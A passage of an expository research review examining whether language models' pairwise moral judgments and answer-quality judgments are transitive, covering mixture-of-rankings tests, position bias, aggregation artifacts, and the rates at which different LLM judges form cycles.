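Wasson and colleagues tested the mixture account more directly. They showed five models pairs of situations that violated different moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical well-being, and asked which situation was morally worse. Each model judged all 21 pairings of seven principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models. The models ran without reasoning, and the experimenters read the choice probabilities from the models'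 scores, so there was no sampling error.

Of the 60 sets, 36 satisfied weak stochastic transitivity. This is far more than chance would produce, because only 0.24% of the possible patterns of majority choices among seven options are transitive. But only 13 sets fitted a mixture of rankings, which suggests that drawing from several rankings does not describe these models well in general.

Both tests are pass-or-fail, so it is hard to tell serious failures from trivial ones. A change from 50.1% to 49.9% in one close pair can make a set fail the weak form. The mixture test can fail over small differences even when the choices are decisive. For example, if x beats y 99% of the time and y beats z 99% of the time, the set fails if x beats z only 97% of the time.

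In eight sets, the choices between each pair of options matched a single ranking at least 90% of the time, but at least three of these sets still failed the mixture test. No triple in such a set can violate the triangle inequality by more than 10 percentage points. The evidence against mixtures is therefore probably weaker than the 22% figure suggests, and the sizes of the failures would be more informative than their number.

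The order of the two situations strongly affected the results. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity, swapping them changed the ranking or which triples violated transitivity. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from worst to second least bad, and the rest of the ranking almost reversed.

A habit of choosing by position can make a model's choices transitive. If the experimenter always lists the principles in the same order, a model that always picks the first situation will produce a perfect ranking, and reversing the order will reverse the ranking. Grok's rankings also differed between levels of severity, so position was probably not the only influence on them.

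Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's 12 sets. The averages for four of the five models satisfied both the weak form and the mixture test, with similar rankings. But for three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the model's separate sets. They call this an aggregation artifact. This is mathematically possible because an average can fit a mixture even when the separate sets do not, although an average of sets that do fit always fits too.

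Their warning also applies to the utilities fitted by Mazeika and colleagues and Zhou and Ackerman, which combine answers from both orders to offset position bias. But Wasson and colleagues averaged over orders and levels of severity together, so their result does not show which kind of averaging made the choices transitive. Averaging over the two orders separately at each level of severity would show this.

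### Cycles among judges

Cycles also appear when models judge the quality of text. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, the judges compared pairs of answers to the same question. GPT-4o's judgments formed a cycle in 4.7% of triples of answers, Llama 4's in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5's in 15.3%. A judge that picked at random would produce cycles in 25%. Such cycles can affect which chatbot ranks first. Chawla and colleagues cite work by Xu and colleagues in which rankings of language models depended on which model the judge used as the baseline.

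If near-ties caused all the cycles in *LFQA-HP-1M*, about 19% of GPT-4o's triples and 61% of Gemini 2.5's must have contained at least two toss-ups. That is possible, since several answers to one question are likely to be closer in value than a kayak and an asteroid. An experimenter could test this by repeating the comparisons in each cyclic triple, using new wordings and both orders. Only about a quarter of the triples would form a cycle again if toss-ups were responsible, but most would if the cause were more systematic.
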